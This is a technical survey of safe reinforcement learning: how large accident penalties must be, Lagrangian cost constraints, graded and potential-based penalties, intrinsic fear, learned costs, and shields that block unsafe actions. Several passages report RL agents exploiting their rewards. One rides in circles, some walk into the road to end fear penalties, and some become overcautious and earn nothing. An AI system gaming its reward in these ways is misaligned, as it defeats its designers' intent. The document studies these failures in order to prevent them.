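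They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward. The one-legged hopper, four-legged "ant" and humanoid must not fall over, and the "cheetah" must not touch the ground with its head. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright, which would have rewarded safety indirectly.

SMBPO earned rewards similar to or higher than those of four methods without a dynamics model (Recovery RL, SQRL and two that adjust a penalty during training), with a fraction of their violations. This comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, because a dynamics model also reduces the amount of real experience needed. A better test compares SMBPO with the same algorithm with C set to zero, which learned about as quickly but had more violations. When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

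SMBPO still had some violations, which its theory allows for. Thomas and colleagues also proved a result for imperfect models, in which the model predicts a set of possible next states and the agent assumes the worst one will occur. This guarantees a safe action only if the true next state is always in the set and at least one action looks good enough even in the worst case. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues averaged over the models instead, because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

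SMBPO also rewards the policy for some randomness, as many modern algorithms do. The exact guarantee no longer applies with such a reward, but *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty can still make the probability of unsafe behaviour as small as the designer likes.

### What chance does to the bound

If outcomes depend on chance, even a careful agent will sometimes pay the penalty. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension, without experiments, that calls an action safe if the lowest achievable risk after it is below p. They assume that any other action leads to an unsafe state within H steps with a probability of at least q. The main condition on the penalty is then

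C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min]/(qγ^H − p).

This makes sense only if qγ^H is greater than p. But the paper also notes that q cannot exceed p, and in that case no penalty satisfies the condition. When two actions have nearly equal risks, such as 9.9% and 10%, the penalty has to be enormous to outweigh even a modest difference in reward.

The formula works if unsafe actions are clearly riskier than safe ones. Suppose safe actions carry a risk below 1% and all others carry at least a 50% risk within 10 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 1.24, nearly twelve times the threshold for a deterministic world.

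Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, approach chance differently. They consider tasks without discounting that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, and define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible. Their "Minmax penalty" is usually

(R_max − R_min) × D/K.

D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish from any state. K, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, one finds the starting state where their chances of a safe ending differ most. K is the smallest of these differences. (Pairs that are equally safe have to be left out, or K would be zero in many ordinary tasks.)

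The derivation compares a risky policy with the safest one. Over a whole episode, the risky policy can collect at most (R_max − R_min) × D more in ordinary rewards. From at least one state, its probability of an unsafe ending is higher by K or more, which lowers its expected return by at least K times the penalty. If the penalty is larger than (R_max − R_min) × D/K, this loss exceeds any extra reward the risky policy could collect.

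Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a safe goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. With a penalty of 1, the agent chooses the unsafe state because finishing there loses less reward. Here D = 2 and K = 1, so the penalty must exceed 2. If chance reduced K to 0.1 and D stayed the same, the penalty would have to exceed 20.

| | Thomas and colleagues | Nangue Tasse and colleagues |
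|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Yes | No |
| Time that matters | From the point of no return to the accident | The whole task |
| Growth with that time | Exponential | Proportional |
| Effect of chance | Not in the main bound | Divides by K |

*ROSARL* also states that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe. That is true in this example but not in general, since an agent that earns 1 at the goal and nothing in the lava will head for the goal even with no penalty.

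D and K are hard to calculate, so the agent estimates the penalty while it learns. It tracks the highest and lowest values it has assigned to any state and uses the difference as the penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state. In a grid world with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were random, fixed penalties near zero led to unsafe policies and penalties near 5 slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When more of the moves were random, the agent learned a larger penalty, but it failed more often because it started next to the lava.

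In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching any hazard. With the learned penalty, it failed far less often than with an ordinary learning algorithm or either of two constraint-based ones, but it earned less reward. The method treats every unsafe ending as equally bad, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that this makes the agent very averse to risk.

### Too small and too large in practice

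In Massiani and colleagues' theory, a penalty can be too small but never too large, because a perfect agent never incurs it. Large penalties can still cause problems during training, when the agent incurs them often. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) explains that rewards are small early in training, so a large penalty outweighs them, and the agent may settle for avoiding it by doing almost nothing. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large penalties make policy updates noisier.

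The range of workable penalties can be narrow. In one simulated task with a four-legged robot, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) found that agents ignored safety at a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward at a weight of 5.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tested this sensitivity in six tasks built on the video game *Doom*. The agent sees only the screen. It earns rewards for actions such as collecting items or hitting targets, and incurs costs for actions such as standing in lava or harming bystanders. The cost was multiplied by a fixed scale and subtracted from the reward. The table shows the average cost per episode at the easiest level. For comparison, the last column gives the cost under a method that adjusts the scale during training to keep the cost within a set limit.

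| Task | No penalty | Scale 0.1 | Scale 0.5 | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Armament Burden* | 109.3 | 9.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 49.8 |
| *Volcanic Venture* | 172.9 | 92.2 | 19.1 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 50.5 |
| *Remedy Rush* | 52.4 | 50.5 | 23.1 | 6.0 | 0.03 | 4.9 |
| *Collateral Damage* | 41.1 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 24.6 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| *Precipice Plunge* | 475.6 | 408.4 | 399.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 43.9 |
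| *Detonator's Dilemma* | 14.3 | 13.3 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 5.3 |

No single scale suits all six tasks. In *Precipice Plunge*, where the agent climbs down into a cave, raising the scale from 0.5 to 1 cut the cost from 399 to 2.3. In *Remedy Rush*, a scale of 2 nearly eliminated the cost, but the agent's reward fell to zero. In *Collateral Damage*, a scale of 2 still left a higher cost than the adjusted weight did. The paper's main experiments also used a scale of 1 and gave somewhat different results, so small differences in the table may mean little.

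A large penalty can work if the designer accepts worse performance. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared a low and a high penalty in two simulated tasks designed so that the ideal path leaves the safe region. In the first, where a wheeled vehicle has to stay in its lane, the high penalty raised the share of safe episodes from 1.8% to 100%, but it also raised the typical sideways error from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. In the second, where a drone flies a loop under a ceiling, the share of safe episodes rose from 47.3% to 99.9% and the position error rose from 1.00 to 1.14 metres. A shielded agent with a learned backup policy was safe in every episode of both tasks, with errors of 0.53 and 0.59 metres, so the high penalty had made the agents more cautious than safety required.

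### Letting training set the weight

Instead of choosing a penalty, the designer can choose how much cost is acceptable. The agent then maximises its reward subject to the constraint that its average cost c stays at or below a limit d. The usual method, called Lagrangian, trains the agent on

reward − λ × cost

and adjusts the weight λ as training proceeds:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(c − d)},

where η sets the speed of adjustment. With d = 5 and η = 0.01, an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.4, and one of 3 lowers it by 0.02. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price for breaking the constraint.

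*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints instead of fixed penalties, points out that a limit is easier to choose than a weight. The meaning of "no more than five bystanders harmed per episode" is clear in advance, but no one can tell what a weight of 0.7 will do until they have trained an agent with it. Each attempt to find a good weight can take a full training run.

However, the weight λ tends to overshoot. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if the policy is already improving. By the time the cost reaches the limit, λ is too high and the agent becomes overcautious. Then λ falls until violations return. A common remedy, PID control, also adjusts λ according to the size of the current excess and how fast the cost is changing. In *Precipice Plunge*, Tomilin and colleagues found that PID control raised the reward from 147 to 232 at about the same cost as the basic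 method.

Researchers are still working on this instability. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that affect the cost and compensates for them. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the problem to the ideal value of the weight λ, which jumps when the cost crosses its limit. For a fixed policy and a limit of 5, the ideal weight is zero at a cost of 4.9 and the largest available at 5.1. The paper adds a term that makes the weight change gradually between the two. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network that gives each state its own weight.

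Even a stable weight controls only the average cost, so it does not make every episode safe. In Yun and colleagues' tests, agents with an adjusted weight safely completed 30.0% of the vehicle episodes and 58.6% of the drone episodes. In *ROSARL*'s harder robot task, the two constraint-based methods often failed even with a cost limit of zero.

Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show why finding the right penalty may not be enough. An agent can stay where it is, or take an action that earns a reward but leads to failure. The designer allows the risky action at most 10% of the time. The agent does best by always taking the risk if the penalty is below 10, and by never taking it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions have the same value, so the agent has no reason to prefer a 10% chance of failure to a 100% chance. The problem disappears if the designer tolerates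 no failures, because any penalty above 10 then gives the right policy.

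## What changes when the penalty grows as danger nears?

A single penalty reduces the agent's reward only when it has an accident, while a graded penalty also reduces it when the agent comes close to danger. Grading can therefore change which behaviour earns the most reward, even where no accident could happen.

### A ledge and a detour

Suppose a robot can take two routes to its destination. The short route takes 10 steps, six of them along a ledge. The long route takes 14 steps and avoids the ledge. Each step costs 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, a robot that falls pays 50 on top of the full cost of the route. If the chance of slipping is p at each ledge step, the short route costs on average

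10 + 50 × [1 − (1 − p)⁶].

| Chance of slipping per ledge step | Long route | Short route, single penalty | Short route, extra cost of 1 per ledge step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| 1% | 14 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| 2% | 14 | 15.7 | 21.7 |

With the single penalty, the robot takes the ledge in the first two cases and the detour in the third. It switches to the detour at a slip chance of about 1.4%. With the extra penalty, it always takes the detour, even where a railing makes slipping impossible and the detour wastes four steps.

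A designer who finds the 1% risk unacceptable could instead raise the fall penalty from 50 to 70. The short route's expected penalty would then be 14.1 at a 1% slip chance, enough to make the robot go round, but would remain 10 behind the railing. So if the only problem is that the single penalty is too small, raising it is a more precise correction than adding a penalty for being on the ledge.

The better argument for a graded penalty is that the robot learns about the ledge sooner. With only the single penalty, it learns nothing about the ledge until it falls, which happens about once in 17 crossings at a 1% slip chance. With a penalty on every ledge step, it starts learning on the first crossing.

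### Charging for danger and refunding it

A designer can give this early feedback without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for a form of reward shaping called potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds the following term to the reward for each step from state s to state s′:

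F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Whatever potential the designer chooses, the policies that are best with the extra term are the ones that were best without it. This is because the terms cancel. Over an episode of T steps, their discounted sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

since every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent cannot change its starting state s₀. The designer sets Φ to zero wherever an episode ends, and in an endless task γᵀ shrinks towards zero. Either way, every policy receives the same total from a given start.

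Let Φ be −1 on the six ledge squares and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The robot gets a penalty of 1 when it steps onto the ledge, no extra penalty while it walks along it, and a reward of 1 when it steps off or falls. A fall still brings the penalty of 50 as well. The total penalty for the short route is therefore still 10, 12.9 or 15.7, and the robot's best choice is unchanged.

No later bonus cancels the extra penalty of 1 per ledge step, so the theorem does not cover it. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that if the designer knows nothing about the environment, only potential-based terms are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The online chapter *Reward Shaping* points out that this proof makes an assumption about which transitions are possible, and that later work needs only a weaker assumption.

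Extra rewards can go wrong in the same way as extra penalties. Klassen's (2016) lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles.

The braking car shows how a potential can speed up learning. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 100, and ignore discounting and all other rewards. Let Φ be 0 where the car can still stop and −100 where it cannot. At 10.5 metres from the obstacle, the car holds its speed and can no longer stop in time, so the extra term is immediately −100. About a second later the car crashes, and an extra term of +100 cancels the crash penalty. The total is still −100, but the agent receives it at the step where it made the mistake.

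To build this potential, the designer has to know which states are irrecoverable, which a lookahead monitor can predict. A less accurate potential still doesn't change which policy is best, though it may help less. *Reward Shaping* also cites Wiewiora's 2003 result that an agent gets the same benefit if the designer instead adds the potential to its initial value estimates.

Because the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, grading the penalty cannot fix a single penalty that was too small to begin with. The theorem also does not cover how many accidents the agent has before it finds that policy.

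### Why an agent can forget rare accidents

An agent that has learned to avoid accidents can later forget how. Deep Q-networks (DQNs) use a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action, and they train on a store of past experience called a replay buffer. Once the agent stops having accidents, no new ones enter the buffer.

Suppose a robot falls 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and never again. If the buffer holds the latest 100,000 steps, it contains no falls by step 110,000. If the buffer keeps everything, falls make up 1% of the data at step 10,000 but 0.01% after a million steps. In both cases, the network keeps training on data with few or no falls, and its estimates near the edge can drift until it rates walking off highly again.

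Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues describe this problem and propose a graded penalty to fix it in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016). They argue that a larger single penalty does not help, because it is lost when the accident drops out of the buffer. An agent that stores each state's value separately in a table does not have the problem, but tables are impractical for large tasks.

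A more obvious remedy is to replay accidents more often, but the evidence is mixed. Lipton and colleagues tried it and found no improvement over an ordinary DQN. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), which compares simulated agents with real mice in a task with a predator, reports that a standard method of prioritised replay sped up learning but hardly changed the agents' behaviour. A buffer with half bad experiences worked best in its 5,000-step experiments.

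In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) split the buffer into safe and unsafe parts. One of the methods they tested had fewer accidents, which they attribute to the split. But that method also blocked dangerous actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the split.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' algorithm, intrinsic fear, keeps a separate record of danger and trains a separate network on it:

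1. The designer labels the unsafe states, which the paper calls catastrophes. In a video game, this might be every loss of a life.
2. When the agent reaches a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode in a safe buffer. The number k is the fear radius. The danger buffer can keep everything because catastrophes are rare.
3. The fear model, a second neural network, learns to tell the two buffers apart. Half of each training batch comes from each buffer, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safety. Its output F(s) estimates the probability that state s leads to a catastrophe within k steps.
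4. When the agent updates its value estimates, the algorithm subtracts F, multiplied by a fear factor λ.

A DQN normally moves its estimate for an action towards the target

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. With intrinsic fear, the target becomes

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

or r − λ if s′ ends the episode in a catastrophe. (The paper drops γ from the second formula.) With λ = 0.5, a state with F = 0.1 costs the agent 0.05 and one with F = 0.8 costs it 0.4. The algorithm raises λ gradually from zero, because Lipton and colleagues found that large values trained more stably that way.

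The labels are only 0 and 1, so the gradation has to come from the network. States that only sometimes precede a catastrophe will appear in both buffers, and the fear model gives them values in between. These values are not true probabilities. If 1% of the states the agent visits belong in the danger buffer, sampling equally from both buffers makes danger look far more common than it is, and a state with the average 1% risk gets F = 0.5.

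### How much reward can fear cost?

No later reward cancels the fear penalty, so it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the original task spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, then the best policy for the penalised task loses at most λε of average reward per step on the original task.

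The proof starts with the original task's best policy, which incurs at most λε per step in penalties. Its average reward in the penalised task is therefore at least its old average minus λε. The best policy for the penalised task does at least as well there, and removing the penalties can only raise its average reward.

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 2%, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. This guarantee depends on the assumption that a good agent rarely needs to go near danger. The ledge behind the railing breaks this assumption because the best route spends six of its 10 steps there. If the fear model marks the ledge as dangerous, ε is 60% and the bound rules out very little. A large fear factor also weakens the bound. Lipton and colleagues used λ = 40 in one experiment, where the bound is informative only if ε is below 2.5%.

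A second theorem covers the loss caused by errors in the fear model. This loss shrinks towards zero as the model gets more training examples, and it grows with λ. The constant in the proof is 3,200, so the theorem is more useful for showing these trends than for estimating the size of the loss.

### From a hill to Atari games

Lipton and colleagues compared ordinary DQNs with DQNs that had intrinsic fear in two toy tasks and three Atari games.

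| Task | Fear radius | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|
| *Adventure Seeker* | 5 steps | no more falls after 14 attempts at most |
| Cart-Pole | 20 steps | far better than the ordinary DQN |
| *Seaquest* | 5 steps | higher reward, similar rate of lost lives |
| *Asteroids* | 5 steps | higher reward, fewer lost lives |
| *Freeway* | 5 steps | learned to score, while the ordinary DQN scored nothing |

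The researchers designed *Adventure Seeker* to provoke forgetting. A player stands on a hill and can move left or right by 0.01 of the hill's width, plus some random noise. The reward rises towards the right, but a player who goes past either edge falls off. A good policy is simply to go right until near the edge, then go left. The DQN learned this quickly, but with more training it began always going right, because that direction had nearly always given more reward.

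In Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius. Some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model gave a non-zero output for exactly the five moves before each catastrophe. By then the agent could no longer save the pole, so the penalty could not teach it which action would have helped. Five steps were enough on the hill, where a player can simply turn round.

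In the more successful Cart-Pole runs, the fear model often output values between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspect that this gradation, from mildly dangerous to certainly doomed, gave the agent a richer signal. Their conjecture, which would directly support grading penalties, comes from inspecting some runs. They did not compare a graded fear model with an all-or-nothing one of the same radius, and their eventual remedy, a radius of 20, changed both how early the warning came and how gradual it was.

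In *Seaquest*, the agent scored higher but lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a strategy that trades lives for points. The short radius may also have contributed, because a submarine that runs out of oxygen was probably in trouble long before the last five steps.

### Fear as a forecast

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, replace the record of past accidents with a forecast. Their method, SAGE, uses an ensemble of learned dynamics models to simulate a few steps ahead and computes

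fear = β × predicted probability of a violation + (1 − β) × model uncertainty,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A driver can therefore pay a penalty for being somewhere unfamiliar even if it is safe. A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on fear during training to keep average fear within a target.

The table gives results on 100 test scenarios built from recorded Waymo traffic. In the adversarial versions, other vehicles create more risk, such as by cutting in suddenly. TD3, like SAC, is a standard learning algorithm, and FNI-RL is an earlier method with a learned fear signal.

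| Method | Collisions, normal traffic | Success, normal traffic | Collisions, adversarial traffic | Success, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 71.0% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| TD3 | 20.6% | 73.4% | 46.6% | 44.0% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 83.8% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 88.4% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

SAGE drove only slightly more slowly than the others, so it did not avoid collisions just by driving very slowly. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the graded penalty, because during training a separately trained driving policy took over whenever fear was too high, and SAGE also learned by imitating that policy.

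### The same cost, two different results

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) compared penalties more directly by keeping the learning algorithms fixed and changing only the cost. It used two constraint-based algorithms in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a goal among hazards. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each policy update so that the expected cost stays within a limit, while PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight of a penalty.

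When only violations incurred a cost and the cost limit was zero, neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian stopped violating the constraint. A limit below zero, which no policy can meet, made CPO safe but greatly reduced its reward, and it made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

He and colleagues then tried a cost for getting closer to a hazard,

c = max{d(previous state) − d(current state), 0},

where d is the distance to the nearest hazard. A robot that moves from 2 metres away to 1.5 pays 0.5, and gets nothing back when it moves away again. CPO quickly learned to avoid all violations but earned much less reward. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and still earned a satisfactory reward.

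The paper attributes the difference to the design of the algorithms. A likely explanation is that a robot can hardly reach its goal without ever moving closer to a hazard, so it cannot meet a limit of zero on this cost. When CPO cannot meet its limit, it focuses on lowering the cost and ignores the reward, while PPO-Lagrangian continues to balance the two.

An appendix reports two variants. The first assigned a cost of 1 to every step that brought the robot no farther from a hazard, however small the step, and both algorithms lost much of their reward. The second let the cost go negative when the robot moved away, and neither algorithm reached zero violations. He and colleagues explain that negative costs make a zero limit meaningless. Apart from discounting, this second variant is also a potential-based term. It sums to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a robot that drives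 through a hazard and out again gets the same total cost as one that goes around it.

### Searching for a better cost

Because none of their hand-made costs suited both algorithms, He and colleagues automated the search. Each candidate cost is a tiny neural network with 41 parameters that reads the robot's hazard sensors and returns a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm adds this to the ordinary cost of a violation. The search then works like selective breeding:

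1. Start with 50 random candidates.
2. Train a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each one.
3. Keep the five candidates whose agents had the fewest violations. If more than five reached zero, keep the five that earned the most reward.
4. Make new candidates by randomly changing the parameters of those five, and repeat.

Every round takes 100 training runs, although they can run in parallel. No candidate in the first round led to zero violations, but later rounds produced more and more that did.

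The researchers ran the search on one task and reused the cost function it selected in other settings. With it, both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reached zero violations with a different task, a different type of obstacle and a wheeled robot. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, and CPO never learned to move usefully with or without the new cost function. The new cost function also lowered the reward.

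When He and colleagues mapped the winning cost, it was high in a band around each hazard and low elsewhere, so the search had in effect found a safety margin. A hand-made margin also led to zero violations once they tripled it, but with much less reward. With the searched cost, the agents stopped committing violations but still incurred some of that cost by passing close to hazards. When they were trained on the searched cost alone, without the ordinary one, some violations came back.

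### Working backwards from a stop signal

A distance-based cost requires someone to define distance from danger. Often the only information available is that a supervisor stopped the agent or rejected a recording of its behavior. Two recent methods use such decisions to infer the costs of earlier steps.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) uses labels that accept or reject a whole episode. Its network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors estimates the probability that the episode is acceptable. Suppose four steps have the factors 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.9. The product is about 0.43, mostly because of the third step. The cost of a step is minus the natural logarithm of its factor, so the four costs are 0, 0.05, 0.69 and 0.11. If the designer wants at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable, the agent has to keep its average total cost per episode below −ln 0.9,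 or about 0.11.

In the paper's main table, the agents' average true cost was below the limit in all eight simulated control tasks, although they had no access to the cost or the limit. A simpler method with the same information exceeded the limit in five tasks and used more labels. In seven of the eight tasks, the agents earned less reward than a PPO-Lagrangian agent with access to the true cost.

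The inferred cost is a weak early warning, though, because it typically peaks close to the moment when the episode crosses the limit. That timing suits tasks like this one, where small violations add up, but for the braking car, a cost that peaks at the collision would come about a second too late.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) presents RCI, a method for learning from recordings that end when a monitor stops the agent. RCI trains a network to predict from the first part of an episode whether the episode will end in a stop. The cost of each step is the change in that prediction. If the predictions after four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 and the monitor then stops the agent, the costs are 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.5. A final correction of 0.1 brings the total to 1, the cost of the stop.

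The total cost of every episode stays the same, so each policy's expected cost is unchanged, and so is the best policy within a given cost limit. The argument closely resembles the one for potential-based shaping, with the network's prediction as the potential. It holds however bad the predictions are, because the correction offsets their errors. But it applies to undiscounted totals, and an algorithm that discounts later costs will give the redistributed costs somewhat more weight.

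Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on simulated highway driving and a simulated robot arm. Some of the training data came from policies that had learned to maximise reward and ignore safety. RCI cut violation rates roughly fivefold, with no statistically significant loss of reward. A method that used only the stop signal learned a map that placed almost all the danger at the point of collision, while in RCI's map the danger rose gradually as the car approached other vehicles.

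This is better evidence for the learning argument than most of the experiments with fear, because the graded costs and the stop signal define the same best policy in theory. Any advantage therefore has to come from how well the algorithm learns. The comparison is still favourable, because the researchers tried several cost limits for each method and reported the policy with the fewest violations.

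### Too much caution

The robot that avoids a railed ledge is too cautious because of where the penalty applies. Xu and colleagues tested how large the penalized area should be. Their agent receives a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of an accident, at a much higher rate when that probability is above a set boundary. With rates of 1 and 10 and a boundary of 0.5, for example, the penalty would be 0.4 for a predicted probability of 0.4 and 6 for a probability of 0.6.

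One experiment varied the boundary at which the steep penalty begins, using a simple task where a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version the puck can stop at once, and in the other it needs about 13 steps to stop from full speed. In both, lowering the boundary widened the steep-penalty zone and slowed learning, and beyond a certain point it prevented no further accidents. With a mild penalty everywhere, the agent still occasionally entered the forbidden area. A steep penalty in a narrow zone worked better here than a mild one everywhere or a steep one over a wide area.

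Tight limits can have a similar effect. Under the strictest limit Gelo and colleagues show for highway driving, RCI's car stayed far from other vehicles and then left the highway.

### Paying the penalty, or escaping it

An agent will accept a graded penalty if the reward is high enough. In *Seaquest*, with a fear factor of 0.5 and a radius of 5, the penalties over the last few steps before a lost life total at most about 3. If shooting a fish earns a reward of 1, shooting three or four extra fish offsets those penalties.

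Penalties can also encourage accidents if an accident ends them. Suppose an agent with intrinsic fear earns no reward in a region where F stays at 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties for staying forever total 0.2λ × 100 = 20λ, while a fatal accident brings a single penalty of λ, so the agent does better to have the accident. Without other rewards, this is true wherever F stays above 1%.

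Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) observed something like this in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. Their agent has to reach a goal along a simulated pavement, and stepping into the road ends the episode without any penalty from the task. An earlier fear method, which compared the current view with stored images of danger, gave the agent a small negative reward of about 0.5 at every step. Walking into the road stopped these penalties, and the average episode shrank from 115 steps without the fear penalty to 61 with it.

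The new method compares short sequences of views with 38 stored examples of walking into danger, and applies the penalty only when the resemblance passes a threshold. The agents survived longer, with episodes averaging between 108 and 135 steps depending on the threshold, but they almost never reached the goal. Their average reward was about 0.001 or less, compared with 0.77 for a method that started with a good policy.

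One remedy is to make the final penalty larger than all the graded penalties combined that the agent could avoid by having an accident. Hu and colleagues include a term for this in a SAGE formula similar to Thomas and colleagues' bound on the single penalty. But their derivation counts the fear penalty only once per episode, while their learning rule subtracts it at every step. With γ = 0.99, a long episode with high predicted danger could reduce the agent's return by up to about 100 times as much as the formula allows for.

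### When the measure of nearness is wrong

Any error in the measure of danger also carries over into a graded penalty. If the penalty depends only on distance, two cars 15 metres from an obstacle receive the same penalty, even if only one can still stop in time.

Learned measures make mistakes that are harder to notice. Gelo and colleagues warn that RCI finds statistical associations rather than causes. In recordings of traffic, for instance, drivers often brake hard just before a collision. A network that predicts collisions may therefore raise its estimate when the car brakes, and RCI would then penalize braking even when it might prevent a crash.

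The extra penalty on the ledge was flawed because it measured location instead of risk. Suppose the robot instead receives an extra penalty of 50p for each ledge step, where p is the chance of slipping there. Behind the railing, it receives no extra penalty, and the short route's total penalty is still 10. At a 1% chance of slipping, the extra penalty is 0.5 per ledge step, which brings the short route's total to 15.9, and the robot takes the detour. The penalty now distinguishes the two cases, but only if the monitor can estimate p.

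## Should the monitor block actions, penalise them or do both?

A shield can prevent an accident, while a penalty only discourages the agent from repeating the action that led to it. But a shielded agent may propose the same action next time, so many designs use both. How well these designs work depends on when the shield intervenes and what the learning algorithm records afterwards.

### Before or after the agent chooses

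A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls pre-shielding and post-shielding. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, further divide post-shields by how they pick the new action. Suppose a car's policy proposes to accelerate, but the car can avoid a crash only by braking at 3 m/s² or more, and its brakes can deliver 5. "Projection" picks the safe action closest to the proposal, so the car brakes at exactly 3 m/s². "Replacement" uses either a fixed emergency action, such as braking at 5, or a random safe action, which could be anything from 3 to 5. (Dynamic model predictive shielding plans its replacement instead.)

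Pre-shielding is simple when there are few actions, because the algorithm can set the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescale the rest. But a pre-shield has to check every action at every step, while a post-shield can start with the one the agent proposed.

The choice also affects what the agent experiences. Projection makes it spend a lot of time exactly on the edge of what is safe, while random replacement makes it try the whole range of safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking (their term for pre-shielding), projection and random replacement on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. All three methods prevented every violation. In the drone task, which was harder, random replacement earned the most reward on average and required the least intervention.

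### What the agent learns from a blocked action

After each step, a learning algorithm records the state, an action, the reward and the next state. If a post-shield changes the action, the designer must decide which action to record. Suppose the car is at 10.5 metres, its policy proposes to hold its speed, and the shield brakes instead.

| Record | Action | Reward | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
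| Proposed action | hold speed | ordinary | "holding speed" here makes the car slow down |
| Proposed action with penalty | hold speed | ordinary minus a penalty | proposing to hold speed here is costly |
| Executed action | brake | ordinary | what braking does, but nothing about holding speed |
| Two records | hold speed, brake | penalised, ordinary | both the cost of the proposal and the effect of braking |

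The lesson in the top row is true as long as the shield stays in place, and false as soon as somebody removes it.

In the drone task, recording the proposed action with a penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions under both replacement and projection. Recording the executed action, alone or as one of two records, helped only under projection and lowered the reward under replacement.

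*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead recommends tying the reward to the action that the shield chose, because otherwise the agent credits the wrong action. Whether this works seems to depend on the learning algorithm. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can learn from actions that another policy chose, but on-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the recorded actions came from their own current policy.

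Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on a pendulum task and two simulated spacecraft-docking tasks. They found a large difference between recording the actions an agent proposed and recording the actions actually executed. On the pendulum task, where the maximum score was 1,000, PPO agents scored about 988 with or without the shield in the test when the algorithm had recorded their proposed actions. When it had recorded executed actions, they scored 851 with the shield and only 307 without it. SAC agents scored about 985 in both tests when the algorithm had recorded executed actions.

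A pre-shield avoids this problem because the proposed action and the executed action are always the same. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that the usual learning updates remain valid when the algorithm masks out invalid actions. It also reports that penalising invalid actions worked much worse as their number grew, and that penalised agents sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

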